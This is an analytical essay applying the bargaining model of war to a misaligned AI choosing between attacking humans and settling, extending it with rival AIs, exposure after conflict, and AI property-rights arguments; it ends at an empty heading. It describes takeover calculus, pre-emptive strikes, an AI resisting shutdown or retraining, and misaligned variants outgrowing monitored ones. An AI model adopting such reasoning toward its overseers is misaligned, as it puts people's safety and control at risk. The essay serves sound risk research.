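# Rival AI systems as a cost to a misaligned AI of fighting humans

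## The bargaining model of war and the question of rivals

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users do not want. If it became powerful enough, it might try to take resources or political control from humans by force. Much of the writing on AI risk is about whether it would succeed, which is a separate question from whether it would choose to fight. Even the winner of a war suffers losses, so an AI that expects to win might still do better by reaching a settlement, an agreement with humans that divides resources or control without war.

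Other AI systems complicate a misaligned AI's choice between fighting humans and settling with them. Suppose an AI runs in one company's data centres and would have a 95% chance of defeating humans if it attacked. Two other companies run systems of about the same ability, with their own goals. The attacker would lose some of its chips and power supply in a war, and the other systems would still be there afterwards. That might give the AI a reason to settle even though humans on their own are too weak to give it one. But the other systems could instead join the attack, or their presence could make the AI attack sooner. Each of these positions has defenders, and comparing them requires a model of why anyone settles instead of fighting.

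### War as a costly lottery

The usual model comes from political science. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states fight when both know beforehand that war is destructive. They should be able to find some division of what they are disputing that each prefers to fighting. On this account, explaining a war requires showing what kept the two sides from such a deal, not just that one state expected to gain from fighting.

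Fearon's example is a dispute over $100. Each party can pay $20 to fight, and each then has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Every split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting.

For a conflict between humans and an AI, two numbers are enough. Let p be the AI's chance of defeating humans, and d the share of the prize that war destroys, where the prize is everything in dispute and has a total size of 1. The limits on a settlement follow in four steps:

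1. War leaves 1 − d for the winner and nothing for the loser. The AI wins with probability p, so war is worth p(1 − d) to it.
2. Humans win with probability 1 − p, so war is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to them.
3. A settlement gives the AI a share x and humans the rest, 1 − x. The AI accepts if x is at least p(1 − d).
4. Humans accept if 1 − x is at least (1 − p)(1 − d). Rearranged, x can be at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), which multiplies out to p(1 − d) + d.

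The AI's share therefore has to lie between p(1 − d) and p(1 − d) + d. This is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both parties prefer to war (at each end, one party is indifferent). Its width is d, the part of the prize that a war would destroy, and this is the amount the parties bargain over.

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to each side and the AI's share can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Goldstein (2025), a philosopher who applied the model to AI in the journal *AI and Society*, uses the same figures. The manuscript of his paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, mistakenly gives the upper limit of the range as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the value of war to the other side, not the most that side would concede. That limit would shrink the range to a single point at p = 0.5 and would fall below the lower limit at any higher p. The error does not affect his conclusion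 that some bargain always beats war, which the correct limit supports.

Fearon lists three assumptions behind the result: there is a true value of p, even if the parties estimate it differently; neither party likes gambling, so a sure half of the prize is at least as good as a coin flip for all of it; and the prize is divisible. He defends the assumption about gambling on the grounds that heads of state normally want to keep their territory and power. That assumption is less secure for an AI whose goals nobody chose. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) name two further simplifications that they make and other work relaxes: the parties are two unitary actors, and war ends the game, so the winner collects what is left of the prize and nobody tries to take it afterwards.

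### How little a likely winner has to offer

If the AI again has a 95% chance of winning and the war destroys only 5% of the prize, war is worth 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 to the AI and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to humans. A settlement would then give the AI between 90.25% and 95.25% of the prize, and humans at most 9.75%.

The most humans can obtain, 9.75%, equals 1 − p(1 − d), or (1 − p) + pd. Five percentage points come from the AI's chance of losing, and the other 4.75 from what it expects to lose to destruction in a war that it wins. The number of people who would die, and how badly humans want to avoid those deaths, do not affect the most the AI would concede. Fearon gives each side its own cost of fighting, and a higher cost to one side extends the bargaining range toward settlements that favour the other, so higher human costs would, if anything, work against humans.

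So the AI's own expected losses cap what humans can get, and the cap is low for an AI that would win easily. At p = 0.99 and d = 0.01, it is just under 2%. Humans could raise the cap by becoming harder to beat or able to destroy more of what the AI wants, but both require capabilities that a much stronger opponent may be able to neutralise.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a similar cap by another route and compares it with the share of resources humans would need to be as well off as they were before AI. In the model, an AI that no longer depends on human labour or infrastructure and does not care about human welfare will accept a deal that keeps humans above that standard only if the share they need is smaller than the AI's cost of conflict. This cost is measured as a fraction of what the AI could produce if it controlled all resources,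 so a fixed amount of damage matters less as the AI becomes more productive. A peaceful agreement that both sides accept can therefore leave humans worse off than if they had never built the AI. Mohseni assumes that the cost shrinks in this way and does not prove it. The assumption fails if the damage humans can do grows as fast as the AI's output.

### Why a deal might fail anyway

Even when a bargaining range exists, the parties may fail to reach a deal. Fearon found two convincing reasons why this happens to rational parties: they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they cannot trust each other to keep the bargain. (A prize that cannot be divided is a possible third, but he thinks side-payments or taking turns could usually solve that.) Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually bad between humans and AI systems. He considers artificial general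 intelligence (AI that can substitute for human labour across much of the economy) that has goals conflicting with human ones, can reason strategically and has roughly human-level power.

The information problem begins with the difficulty of estimating each side's chance of winning. A score on a multiple-choice benchmark does not translate into a chance of winning a war. No such war has happened before, the weapons might be mostly digital, and the inner workings of AI systems are hard to interpret. Goldstein acknowledges that uncertainty alone would do no harm if both sides were uncertain in the same way, but he expects them to analyse evidence differently and to bluff. He also expects some people to be so sure that AIs will remain docile that they put the human chance of victory at 100%.

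In the model, no division of the prize satisfies both sides if the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the human estimate of that chance by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war destroys. That threshold is 25 percentage points when war destroys 20% of the prize, and just over five points when it destroys 5%. In the 5% case, if the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.95 and humans put it at 0.85, the AI holds out for 90.25% of the prize and humans will concede no more than 85.75%. So when war would destroy little and the AI would probably win, humans get the smallest settlements, and a modest misjudgement of the odds can also prevent any settlement.

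Power shifts cause the problem of trust. AI systems tend to improve through more data and computing, sudden jumps in ability, and perhaps self-improvement. Humans who settle with an AI today may later face a stronger AI that can demand new terms. In a made-up example, the prize is worth 1 this year and 10 over all later years, war destroys 20% of whatever is at stake, and the AI's chance of winning rises from 0.5 now to 0.95 next year. Whoever wins now keeps the later years too, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 11 = 4.4 to humans. If they settle, the AI can offer them at most the whole of this year's prize. Later it will concede no more than 24% of the remaining 10, because it could then expect 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% by force. Humans can therefore get at most 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 by settling, so they do better to attack at once. A permanent even split would give each side 5.5, which is better than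 war for both, but the AI cannot bind its stronger future self to it. An AI that foresees the human attack has a reason to strike first.

Some concessions would shift power between the AI and humans. Goldstein's examples are a right for the AI to improve itself and an off-switch for humans to control. Granting either would make one side stronger in the next round of bargaining, so neither is easy to trade.

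He also says the model would be useless for systems far stronger than humans, just as nobody needs a theory of bargaining to understand people who step on ant-hills. The costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power widens, so in the formulas p goes to 1, d goes to 0, and the share humans could obtain goes to 0. A commenter on *Will AI and Humanity Go to War*, the introduction to the paper that Goldstein posted on the forum LessWrong, goes further. The commenter pictures AI doom as more like a hurricane or an asteroid, and thinks that learning how ants might negotiate would be a small part of the ants' survival problem.

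That is hard to answer if there is only one AI. But the limit concerns the damage that humans can do, and an AI could be far more capable than humans while being roughly level with the systems of two competing companies. If war with humans weakened its position against those systems, that loss would not shrink as humans fell further behind.

### Where the rivals are missing

Goldstein does not consider what other AIs might do to an AI that attacked humans and won, because his model has two parties. He notes that the AI side could be a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a union or government of AIs that differ from one another, but he thinks this structure matters less than the structure of the game the two sides are playing. His policy proposals include dividing AIs by building systems with very different architectures, or by giving each a strong attachment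 to an existing human state. This would make it harder for them to act together against humans, and so make an attack less likely to succeed.

Other formal work also models two parties. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) sets up a game between one AGI, which cooperates or fights, and human authorities, who trust it or try to shut it down first. Mohseni treats the AI population as a single bargaining party for most of the paper. When AIs do compete in it, they compete to work with humans or to grow faster than one another, and none waits for a war to weaken a rival.

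A rival AI, for the present purpose, is any AI system whose goals differ from those of the misaligned AI and which could take resources or control from it. Three kinds matter:

- **Other developers' systems.** These run on hardware that the misaligned AI does not control, and they may be close to it in ability.
- **Instances and successors with different goals.** An instance is one running copy of a model, and many can run at once. A successor is a later system that replaces an earlier one. Rivals of this kind could arise inside the AI's own data centres, and a successor need not exist yet when the war begins.
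- **Human-aligned AIs.** These act for humans, either as their allies in the conflict or as a challenge the winner must face once it is over.

An ally and a later challenger both make an attack less attractive, but in different ways. An AI that fights beside humans lowers p, the attacker's chance of winning the war itself. If p falls from 0.95 to 0.80, with 5% of the prize still at risk, war is worth only 0.76 to the attacker, and humans can obtain up to 24% of the prize instead of 9.75%. The two-party model needs no change to handle this, since the ally becomes part of the human side. Political scientists mostly treat outsiders the same way. Fearon includes the intentions of third states among the things a government may know privately when it estimates its odds, and Baliga and Sjöström note that defensive alliances can balance an aggressor, though alliances can also be offensive and destabilising.

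A rival that stays out of the fighting does not change p, so the AI still beats humans 95 times in 100. But the rival can reduce the value of winning. The figure of 0.9025 assumes that the winner keeps whatever the war has not destroyed, and a winner with damaged data centres and a strong rival may not keep it. The rival would also have been there after a settlement, and might have attacked then too, so its mere existence is not a reason against fighting. Rivals make fighting less attractive only through exposure, the extra risk of losing to them that the AI bears because it fought humans instead of settling.

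One system can matter in both ways. An AI that a government runs for its own defence might fight on the human side from the first day, which would lower the attacker's chance of winning. If the humans lose and that AI keeps its data centres, the attacker still has to deal with it.

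## The view that rival AIs give a reason to settle

If an AI settled with humans, it would face rival AIs with its data centres intact and perhaps with human help, rather than in whatever condition a war had left it. If that difference is large, the AI should accept a smaller share of what is at stake than its chance of beating humans would suggest.

A commenter in an online forum discussion of legal rights for AI systems imagined an AI deciding whether to join other AIs in an attack on humans. Its allies would think as fast as it does, would have just shown how ruthless they can be, and would not yet control the servers and power grid they all run on. If bandwidth ran short after the victory, the AIs would fight one another over it. Humans who offered the AI a secure legal position might therefore be less dangerous to it than its allies.

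### How fighting could expose an AI

A war uses up chips, electricity and computing time that the AI could otherwise use to defend itself against rivals. The share d already includes what the war destroys. Exposure to rivals is a further loss, because a weakened AI is more likely to lose what survives the war. An AI that lost 5% of its data centres in the war might then lose the other 95% to a rival that had lost none.

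An attack also gives information away. Rivals that had taken the AI for an obedient product would learn that it has its own goals and will use force to pursue them, and they could study its methods. If it broke into a government's systems through a software flaw, everyone else could repair that flaw. Some of this would come out under a settlement too, since an AI cannot bargain over its goals without admitting that it has them. *Agenda*, a proposal for infrastructure that would let humans trade with partially misaligned AIs, treats this as an obstacle to any deal, because the AI has to reveal itself without humans shutting it down or using its disclosures against it. Exposure therefore counts only what a war would reveal beyond this, mostly the AI's abilities and its readiness to attack. Even that could help the AI if a display of strength deterred rivals.

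Humans could also be useful partners against other AIs, because they own factories and power stations and can fight. An AI that attacks them loses this help, and a rival may gain it. Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) models a related case in which several equally strong superintelligences can each take what they like from the humans in their own area, but not from one another. An AI that steals everything drives some of those humans to move their production permanently to a rival's area, while one that takes less (Thompson calls this skimming) keeps them. Suppose stealing brings the AI 10 in the first period and 2 in every later one, and skimming brings 6 in every period. The AI will skim if income one period from now is worth at least half as much to it as income today. The humans' ability to leave restrains the AI, since nobody in this version of the model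 can punish it. That check disappears if they cannot move, if the AIs collude, or if one AI is far stronger than the rest. Thompson argues that even then a patient AI would not take everything, because humans left with nothing would produce less for it to take later, but that restraint does not come from rivals.

When humans leave, Thompson's AI loses income but not security, because its rivals never attack it. If the rivals could attack, the loss would be worse, because the departing humans would be producing for an opponent.

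The argument works only if humans have something that AIs need. Mohseni finds that competition among AIs for human partners raises the human share only to the extent that the AIs still depend on humans. If 10% of an AI's output depends on human cooperation, the AI would give up at most 10% of resources to keep that cooperation. Humans also compete with one another. If an AI can get the same input from any of several human groups, none of them can demand anything in return for it, and an AI at war with one country might find a replacement supplier in another. Losing human partners would therefore matter less to AIs as they became more self-sufficient.

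Even if the AI lost nothing in the war, rivals could use the time to seize chips it had left unguarded or to build more of their own. They would have far more chance to do this in a war that lasted months than in one that ended within hours. Rivals might also intervene to stop the AI from winning. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) suggests that one AI might block another's attempt to exterminate humans because it expects the other to gain more from human extinction than it would itself.

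Wu quotes a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and the fisherman profits. Wu applies it to AIs that fight one another while humans profit. In the argument for settling, an AI and humans fight and a rival AI profits. The rival's profit is a third-party gain, something an outsider gets because two others fought. Neither the AI nor humans get any of it, so for them it is as bad as destruction. In the two-party model, they save d by settling. With rivals present, they also save whatever extra the rivals would have taken because of the war, which they can divide between them too.

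### Adding rivals to the model

Let w be the AI's chance of keeping its holdings against rivals if it wins a war with humans, and v its chance if it settles instead. For simplicity, assume that the AI either keeps everything or loses everything, and that rivals threaten only the AI.

1. Without rivals, war is worth p(1 − d) to the AI. It now keeps its winnings only with probability w, so war is worth p(1 − d)·w.
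2. A settlement gives it a share x, which it keeps with probability v, so settling is worth x·v.
3. The AI settles if x·v is at least p(1 − d)·w.
4. Dividing by v gives the smallest share it will accept, p(1 − d)·w/v.

With p = 0.95 and d = 0.05, the AI's minimum share without rivals was 0.9025. If w is 0.7 and v is 0.9, it falls to 0.9025 × 0.7/0.9, or about 0.70, and the most humans could obtain rises from 9.75% to about 30%. These values of w and v are only illustrative, and the table shows results for other values.

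| Chance of keeping holdings after a settlement (v) | Chance after winning a war (w) | Smallest share the AI accepts | Most humans could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 90.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 54.15% | 45.85% |

When both chances are 0.5, rivals are as likely as not to take everything the AI has, but it concedes no more than it would if they did not exist, because it faces the same danger after a settlement. Rivals change what the AI will accept only if w and v differ. If winning made the AI safer than settling, w would exceed v and the AI would demand more. The two would be equal if all AIs acted together. Because the model divides w by v, a gap of 20 percentage points matters more when the AI is already insecure in peacetime, as the last row shows.

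The result holds even for an AI that is certain to beat humans. Without rivals, the share humans could obtain shrinks to zero as p approaches 1 and d approaches 0. With rivals, the AI's minimum approaches w/v, so humans could still obtain up to 22% if w is 0.7 and v is 0.9. Mohseni's assumption that the AI's cost of conflict becomes negligible as its output grows would also fail if the rivals grew as fast as the AI, because the AI would be risking a fraction of everything it has rather than a fixed amount of damage.

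This view partly answers *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which holds that negotiation relies on a balance of power. It argues that peace is stable if each side sees that attacking could lead to its own destruction, and in doubt once one side can destroy the other with high certainty. That is true of two parties, but among three or more, a balance between the AIs could deter an attack on humans even if the humans have no comparable power themselves.

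Exposure also leaves more room for error in estimating who would win. In the example, the range of possible settlements is five percentage points wide without rivals and about 25 points wide with them. If the AI puts its chance of victory at 95%, a deal without rivals is possible only if humans put that chance at about 90% or higher, but with rivals, at w = 0.7 and v = 0.9, the human estimate can be as low as about 69%.

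But w and v give the two sides something new to disagree about. The AI knows its own defences better than humans do, and it gains in bargaining if humans believe that no rival could hurt it. Humans therefore have reason to discount what it says about its defences, even though it will sometimes be telling the truth. If humans think w is 0.7 when it is really 0.9, equal to v, they may hold out for 25% of the prize when the AI will concede no more than 9.75%.

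### If humans are exposed as well

Rivals could also take what humans hold. Suppose humans would keep their share with probability 0.8 after a settlement, but only 0.4 after a war they had won with heavy losses. This risk lowers the value of war to them from 0.0475 to 0.0475 × 0.4 = 0.019. The smallest settlement they would accept therefore falls from 4.75% of the prize to 0.019/0.8, or about 2.4%.

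Human exposure therefore makes a deal easier to reach by lowering the minimum share humans will accept, while the AI's minimum stays at about 70%. A 30% share for humans is also worth less than it appears, because they have a one-in-five chance of losing it and so can expect to keep only about 24% of the prize.

The AI's safety may then depend on how well humans can defend their share. If rivals can easily seize the 30% the AI conceded, the concession strengthens the AI's opponents and lowers v. The AI would prefer to hand over things that rivals cannot use, or to make joint defence part of the settlement. If joint defence raised v from 0.9 to 0.95, the largest share humans could obtain would rise from about 30% to 33.5%. This is perhaps the most favourable case for humans, because the AI would have a use for them as allies as well as a reason to avoid fighting them.

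### How much of the gain humans would get

The model gives the largest share that humans could obtain, and they may get far less. If humans are not themselves exposed to the rivals, they will still accept as little as 4.75%, and any AI share between about 70% and 95% is better than war for both sides. Rivals reduce the minimum share the AI will accept without raising the humans' minimum.

*Agenda* describes a settlement close to the least humans might accept. The AI asks for 99.9% of the reachable universe and leaves humans the rest, and humans agree because they would almost certainly lose a fight. Exposure to rivals would give such an AI a further reason to make that offer instead of attacking, but no reason to offer more. In Mohseni's model, as the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, humans get only the larger of what they would have had if bargaining failed and what the AI must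 give them to keep them productive. To get more, humans need a better alternative to the deal. Thompson's humans have one because they can move to another AI, so rivals that want to attract humans would raise the human share more than rivals that only threaten the AI.

In Thompson's main case, rivals give an AI a reason to settle with humans, but they do not always have that effect. In another part of the paper, many superhuman AIs each have only a tenuous claim to what humans produce. Each would steal everything it found, because if it left humans enough to go on producing, another AI might take the later output. The humans respond by producing only enough to live on unless an AI pays them in advance, which works only if the AI is patient and still wants what they make.

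A settlement that depends on rivals may also last only as long as they do. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers compromises in which humans share power with misaligned systems that they cannot correct, or cannot correct without unacceptable consequences. It says such arrangements are easiest to imagine when there are several powerful actors, but warns that systems with long-term goals would probably keep trying to increase their power after the compromise. An AI that settled with humans to stay strong against its rivals could renegotiate after defeating them. Mohseni advises building, while humans still have leverage, ways to bind an AI to future terms, since a later agreement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

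### Which rivals make settling attractive

The argument is most straightforward for other developers' systems, which could stay out of the war and come through undamaged. The AI's strength relative to theirs is what matters, so if the war brought down a power grid that the AI and its rivals all depend on, the rivals would be weaker too, and w might hardly fall.

The case is less simple for an AI's own instances and successors. To fight humans, an AI might have to run many more instances and give them weapons, money and freedom to act on their own. If their goals differed from its own, it would be arming its rivals. Thompson cites an early version of this argument by the economist Gans (2018), who suggested that an AI whose goal was to make paperclips might not try to seize all resources because it might be unable to control the AIs it sent to acquire them. Thompson sets this argument aside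 by assuming a superintelligence that could control any such AIs.

The threat of being replaced by a successor can give a misaligned AI a reason to settle or a reason to fight. If the AI had to build a more capable successor to win the war, or to run an economy without human workers, it could avoid creating that rival by settling. But human developers may build successors in peacetime, and an AI that defeated humans could stop them. The threat of replacement would therefore probably favour a settlement only if its terms limited the training of new models.

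Human-aligned AIs could produce the largest gap between w and v. A rival with unrelated goals may attack after either a settlement or a war, but an AI that acts for humans has little reason to attack a party that is keeping its agreement with them. If v were 0.95 and w only 0.5, the misaligned AI would accept about 47.5% of the prize, and humans could obtain up to 52.5%. This works only if the aligned AI would survive the humans' defeat and the misaligned AI expects it to keep fighting for whatever humans remain.

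To remain a deterrent, an aligned rival also has to stay aligned. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cautions that an AI whose designers succeeded in aligning it may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. Mohseni's model shows how this could happen to a population of AIs. Aligned variants leave some resources to humans, misaligned ones leave none, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. Misaligned variants spread unless their expected punishment is at least as large as the share that aligned ones give away. If aligned AIs leave humans 10%, and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones and take 15% of their resources, the expected punishment is only 7.5%, so misaligned AIs take over. An attacker that expected this would have less to fear from aligned AIs the longer it waited.

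### Who has made the argument

Writers have mostly made this argument in passing. The more familiar arguments for deals with misaligned AIs involve only humans and one AI, and don't depend on whether other AIs exist. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the philosopher Will MacAskill's view that a misaligned model might prefer a deal with humans to an attempted takeover, and the law professor Peter Salib's point that an agent with no cooperative options is left with uncooperative ones.

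The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the most developed discussion of whether several AIs would be better for humans than one, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem. The problem is how likely it is that a single superintelligence, rather than several, will shape the future. They spend most of the draft modelling how one AI might disable the others before they can defend themselves, but first they consider which outcome is safer for humans. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is on humans' side. If a large number survive, about 10% of them should be aligned and can advocate for humans. Even if most are misaligned, humans might have influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

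The thought experiment assumes that the AIs' chances of being aligned are independent. Under that assumption, the chance that none is aligned is 35% with ten AIs and about 0.5% with fifty. But if developers train their systems in similar ways, the same mistake could misalign all of them, and a large population would offer little more safety than a single AI. Mohseni also disagrees that a critical mass of aligned AIs is enough. He argues that every AI with substantial resources has to be sufficiently aligned, because those that give nothing to humans outgrow the rest.

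Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favour having several AIs, but they acknowledge that long wars between AIs could kill humans as bystanders. If such wars were likely enough, humans might do better to take their chances once on a single AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the choice a real dilemma. A single system would hold absolute power over humanity, but interactions among several would be so hard to predict that nobody could be confident they would help humans.

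None of this is quite the argument from exposure, which is that an AI has reason to settle if fighting humans would leave it more vulnerable to other AIs than settling would. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein look to aligned AIs and coalitions for safety, and do not argue that a war with humans would weaken the AI that started it. The argument from exposure does not require any AI to be aligned. Under that argument, humans could obtain a settlement even if neither the AI they face nor any of its rivals cared about them.

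## The view that attacking humans would undermine rules that protect AIs from one another

An AI could defeat humans without losing any data centres and still be less safe afterwards. Suppose several AIs own companies, chips and land under one legal system, and each leaves the others' property alone because it expects the same treatment in return. If one of them seizes everything humans own, the others may stop expecting that treatment. They might refuse to trade with the attacker, or seize its property before it can seize theirs. The attacker would be as strong as before, but its chance of keeping its holdings after the war (w) would have fallen below its chance after a settlement (v).

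### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, made this argument in an online debate about whether misaligned AIs would take over once they could. It has five steps:

1. Many AIs exist, with different goals and different amounts of power, and none can overpower all the others.
2. AIs are much better at earning money than humans, so they come to own most of the world's wealth without violence.
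3. Humans are by then too weak to threaten them. AIs could easily kill humans, but would remove no real danger by doing so.
4. AIs want protection against theft by other AIs, including newer and more capable ones.
5. Stealing from humans would weaken that protection, so AIs have reason not to do it.

Barnett compares humans in this future to the very old today. He suggests that institutions don't confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80 partly because younger people would wonder whether they were next. AIs also age, in that newer ones outperform them, and they might see humans as the first of many outdated generations.

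The argument gets stronger as humans own a smaller share of wealth. If AIs own 99% of all wealth, taking the rest makes them about 1% richer, and a drop from 90% to 89.1% in their chance of keeping their holdings would cancel the gain. If humans still own half, seizing it doubles the AIs' wealth, and the chance would have to drop from 90% to 45% to cancel the gain. So the rules protect humans least early on, when humans still own most of the wealth.

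One of Barnett's opponents expected misaligned AIs to obey the law only while they gathered power and trust, and to break it once nobody could punish them. Barnett doubts that an AI would reach that point, because other AIs would still be there. Another opponent thought that weaker groups in history had fared badly in similar situations even when the stronger side was divided.

### Assadi's case for AI property rights

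The AIs in Barnett's argument have property to lose. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that humans should ensure that AIs have property by letting them earn wages, own things and make contracts. Companies own today's AI systems, and an AI that is itself property gains nothing from secure ownership, so the argument gives these systems no reason to refrain from attacking humans.

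Assadi sees secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that each party keeps to because it expects the others to. The parties don't have to like one another, be equally strong or even trade directly. His example is Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then fear for their own property, and would work and invest less.

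His evidence that such fear is ruinous comes from Russia after the revolution, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. In a February 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so it is hard to say how much of the collapse the policy caused. Because the Bolsheviks attacked private property in general, their failure is evidence that a complex economy needs secure property, but it doesn't show that taking everything from one group would make everyone else insecure.

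The interviewer, Daniel Filan, drew out the argument's other assumptions. The AIs need goals that persist from one situation to the next, or they would have no use for savings. They must differ in ability, and AI progress must continue long enough for most of them to expect to become obsolete. They also can't hate humans so much that they would attack whatever the consequences. Finally, no single AI or closely coordinated group of AIs can get so far ahead that it no longer needs anyone else. Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips, at 5–10%. He expects AIs to remain worse than humans at some tasks for a long time, and therefore to work within human property law during that time.

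Filan also asked why a company would pay to build an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi answered that companies would train AIs to hand over their wages, or that the law could give the developer a share. Filan replied that if developers can train an AI to give away its income, they can presumably train it to do whatever else they want, and then property rights add little. Assadi thinks the first AIs may well be aligned, but he expects values to drift over many generations and wants property rights in place for the later ones.

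### Trade as a separate reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a similar set of rights: to make contracts, hold property and sue over harm. They argue from a model in which humanity plays against a single AI, not from what AIs might do to one another. Under current law, the AI's owner can shut it down or retrain it, and would want to if it were misaligned, so the AI has reason to resist. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack.

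A treaty would not reliably keep humans and an AI from attacking each other, because if either side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose a long series of small contracts that courts can enforce, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their example of a sale, buyer and seller each get 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does. Someone who cheats a partner who performs gets 5 if there is no court, so neither performs. Enforcement reduces that 5 to 2, so both do better by keeping the bargain. If humans and an AI can expect gains like these for years, each would lose more from ending the trade than it could take by force. Peace still isn't guaranteed, since each side would want to strike if it expected the other to.

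This argument works even if there is only one AI, but humans must have something to sell. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the work better itself, because people don't need AI chips to live. If it is short of electricity, humans are competing for the same resource, and it would do better to let them starve. Other AIs might punish an AI that attacked humans, providing the enforcement that a treaty lacks. But Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, partly because AIs that could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves might lose the incentive to keep the peace.

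Assadi argues that AIs would leave humans alone in order to protect AI property, even if humans could do no useful work and lived entirely on income from land and shares. Because his argument doesn't rely on human labor, it requires rival AIs, unlike Salib and Goldstein's.

In Thompson's model of superintelligences competing for human producers, the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither credibly punish theft nor leave, and the AI cares little about the future. The threat of punishment gives only partial protection. Humans will punish a theft only if doing so would leave them better off than tolerating it, so an AI could get away with many small thefts. An AI with no rivals might even commit to a fixed tax rate to encourage people to produce more.

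None of these restraints is a rule among AIs. Thompson's superintelligences leave one another alone because they are equally strong, whereas Barnett and Assadi's argument requires AIs that could rob one another but choose not to.

### Rules that leave humans out

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that AIs that depend on property rules could agree to apply them only to AIs. Other AIs could still trust an AI that took from humans, just as someone who saw a farmer take eggs from a hen would not conclude that he was a thief and refuse to do business with him. The page also predicts that if a city's laws gave most of the property to mice, the humans living there would end up in control of it, though nobody could say when or how.

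The model gives an idea of how much this matters. Let q be the chance that an attack on humans causes the rules among AIs to collapse. Suppose an AI keeps its holdings with probability 0.9 while the rules last and 0.5 if they collapse. After defeating humans, its chance of keeping them is w = 0.9 − 0.4q. With a 95% chance of victory and 5% of the prize destroyed, as before, humans could obtain up to 49.9% if collapse were certain. The limit is 13.8% at q = 0.1 and the original 9.75% at q = 0. The comparison with the hen amounts to the claim that q is close to zero.

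The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* adds that AIs may be able to inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others can verify their honesty. They would then learn little from past conduct toward humans that they couldn't check directly. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that AIs that still predict behaviour from past behaviour will care about precedent. This reply answers the point about inspection but not the one about the hen, because people judge the farmer by his past behaviour and still trust him.

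Assadi has a better reply, which is that AIs would struggle to agree on whom the rules should protect. In the AXRP interview, he imagines three grades of AI, with A the weakest and C the strongest. If the AIs take everything from humans because humans are useless, the A systems can see that they are next. Filan objected that the A systems still do useful work, so the others could take only from those who do none. Assadi replied that the A systems will probably be useless one day too, and will want to keep what they have saved.

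That counts against a line based on usefulness, but not against one between humans and AIs, because an obsolete AI is still an AI. Assadi doubts that AIs would choose this line, since he expects humans and AIs to work together in mixed organisations, and most divisions between groups never lead to war. But he thinks denying AIs rights would make the division more obvious, as slavery did between slaves and free people. Human law already treats humans as owners and AIs as property, so AIs would already have a line they could all recognise.

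Some AIs might also be too capable to fear obsolescence. Filan imagined top systems doing 60% of all work, weaker ones 40% and humans none. Assadi thought the weaker systems might respond to an attack on humans with a general strike, or demand higher wages. The top systems could then kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured hardware, so they would have more to gain from conquest than a human army does. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land, and that weak AIs facing seizure could destroy their own data centres. Neither man was sure how hard that would be.

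Filan pointed out that humans could already set this kind of precedent by not killing animals, in the hope that stronger AIs would treat humans the same way. Yet he thought that even among people who work on AI risk, most are not vegetarian. Assadi replied that most people have never considered the idea, while AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. That doesn't explain why people who work on AI risk still eat meat. He also said that animals themselves don't follow any rule against killing and can't understand an offer to trade, whereas humans can, even if they don't understand everything AIs do. Amazon, for example, doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he may not understand how Amazon is organised.

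The rules might also be too fragile to be worth protecting. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. If 100 AIs act independently, the chance that at least one seizes property is 39%. An AI that expects the rules to break anyway has a lower v, so it gains less from its own restraint. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another.

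### Expropriation in history

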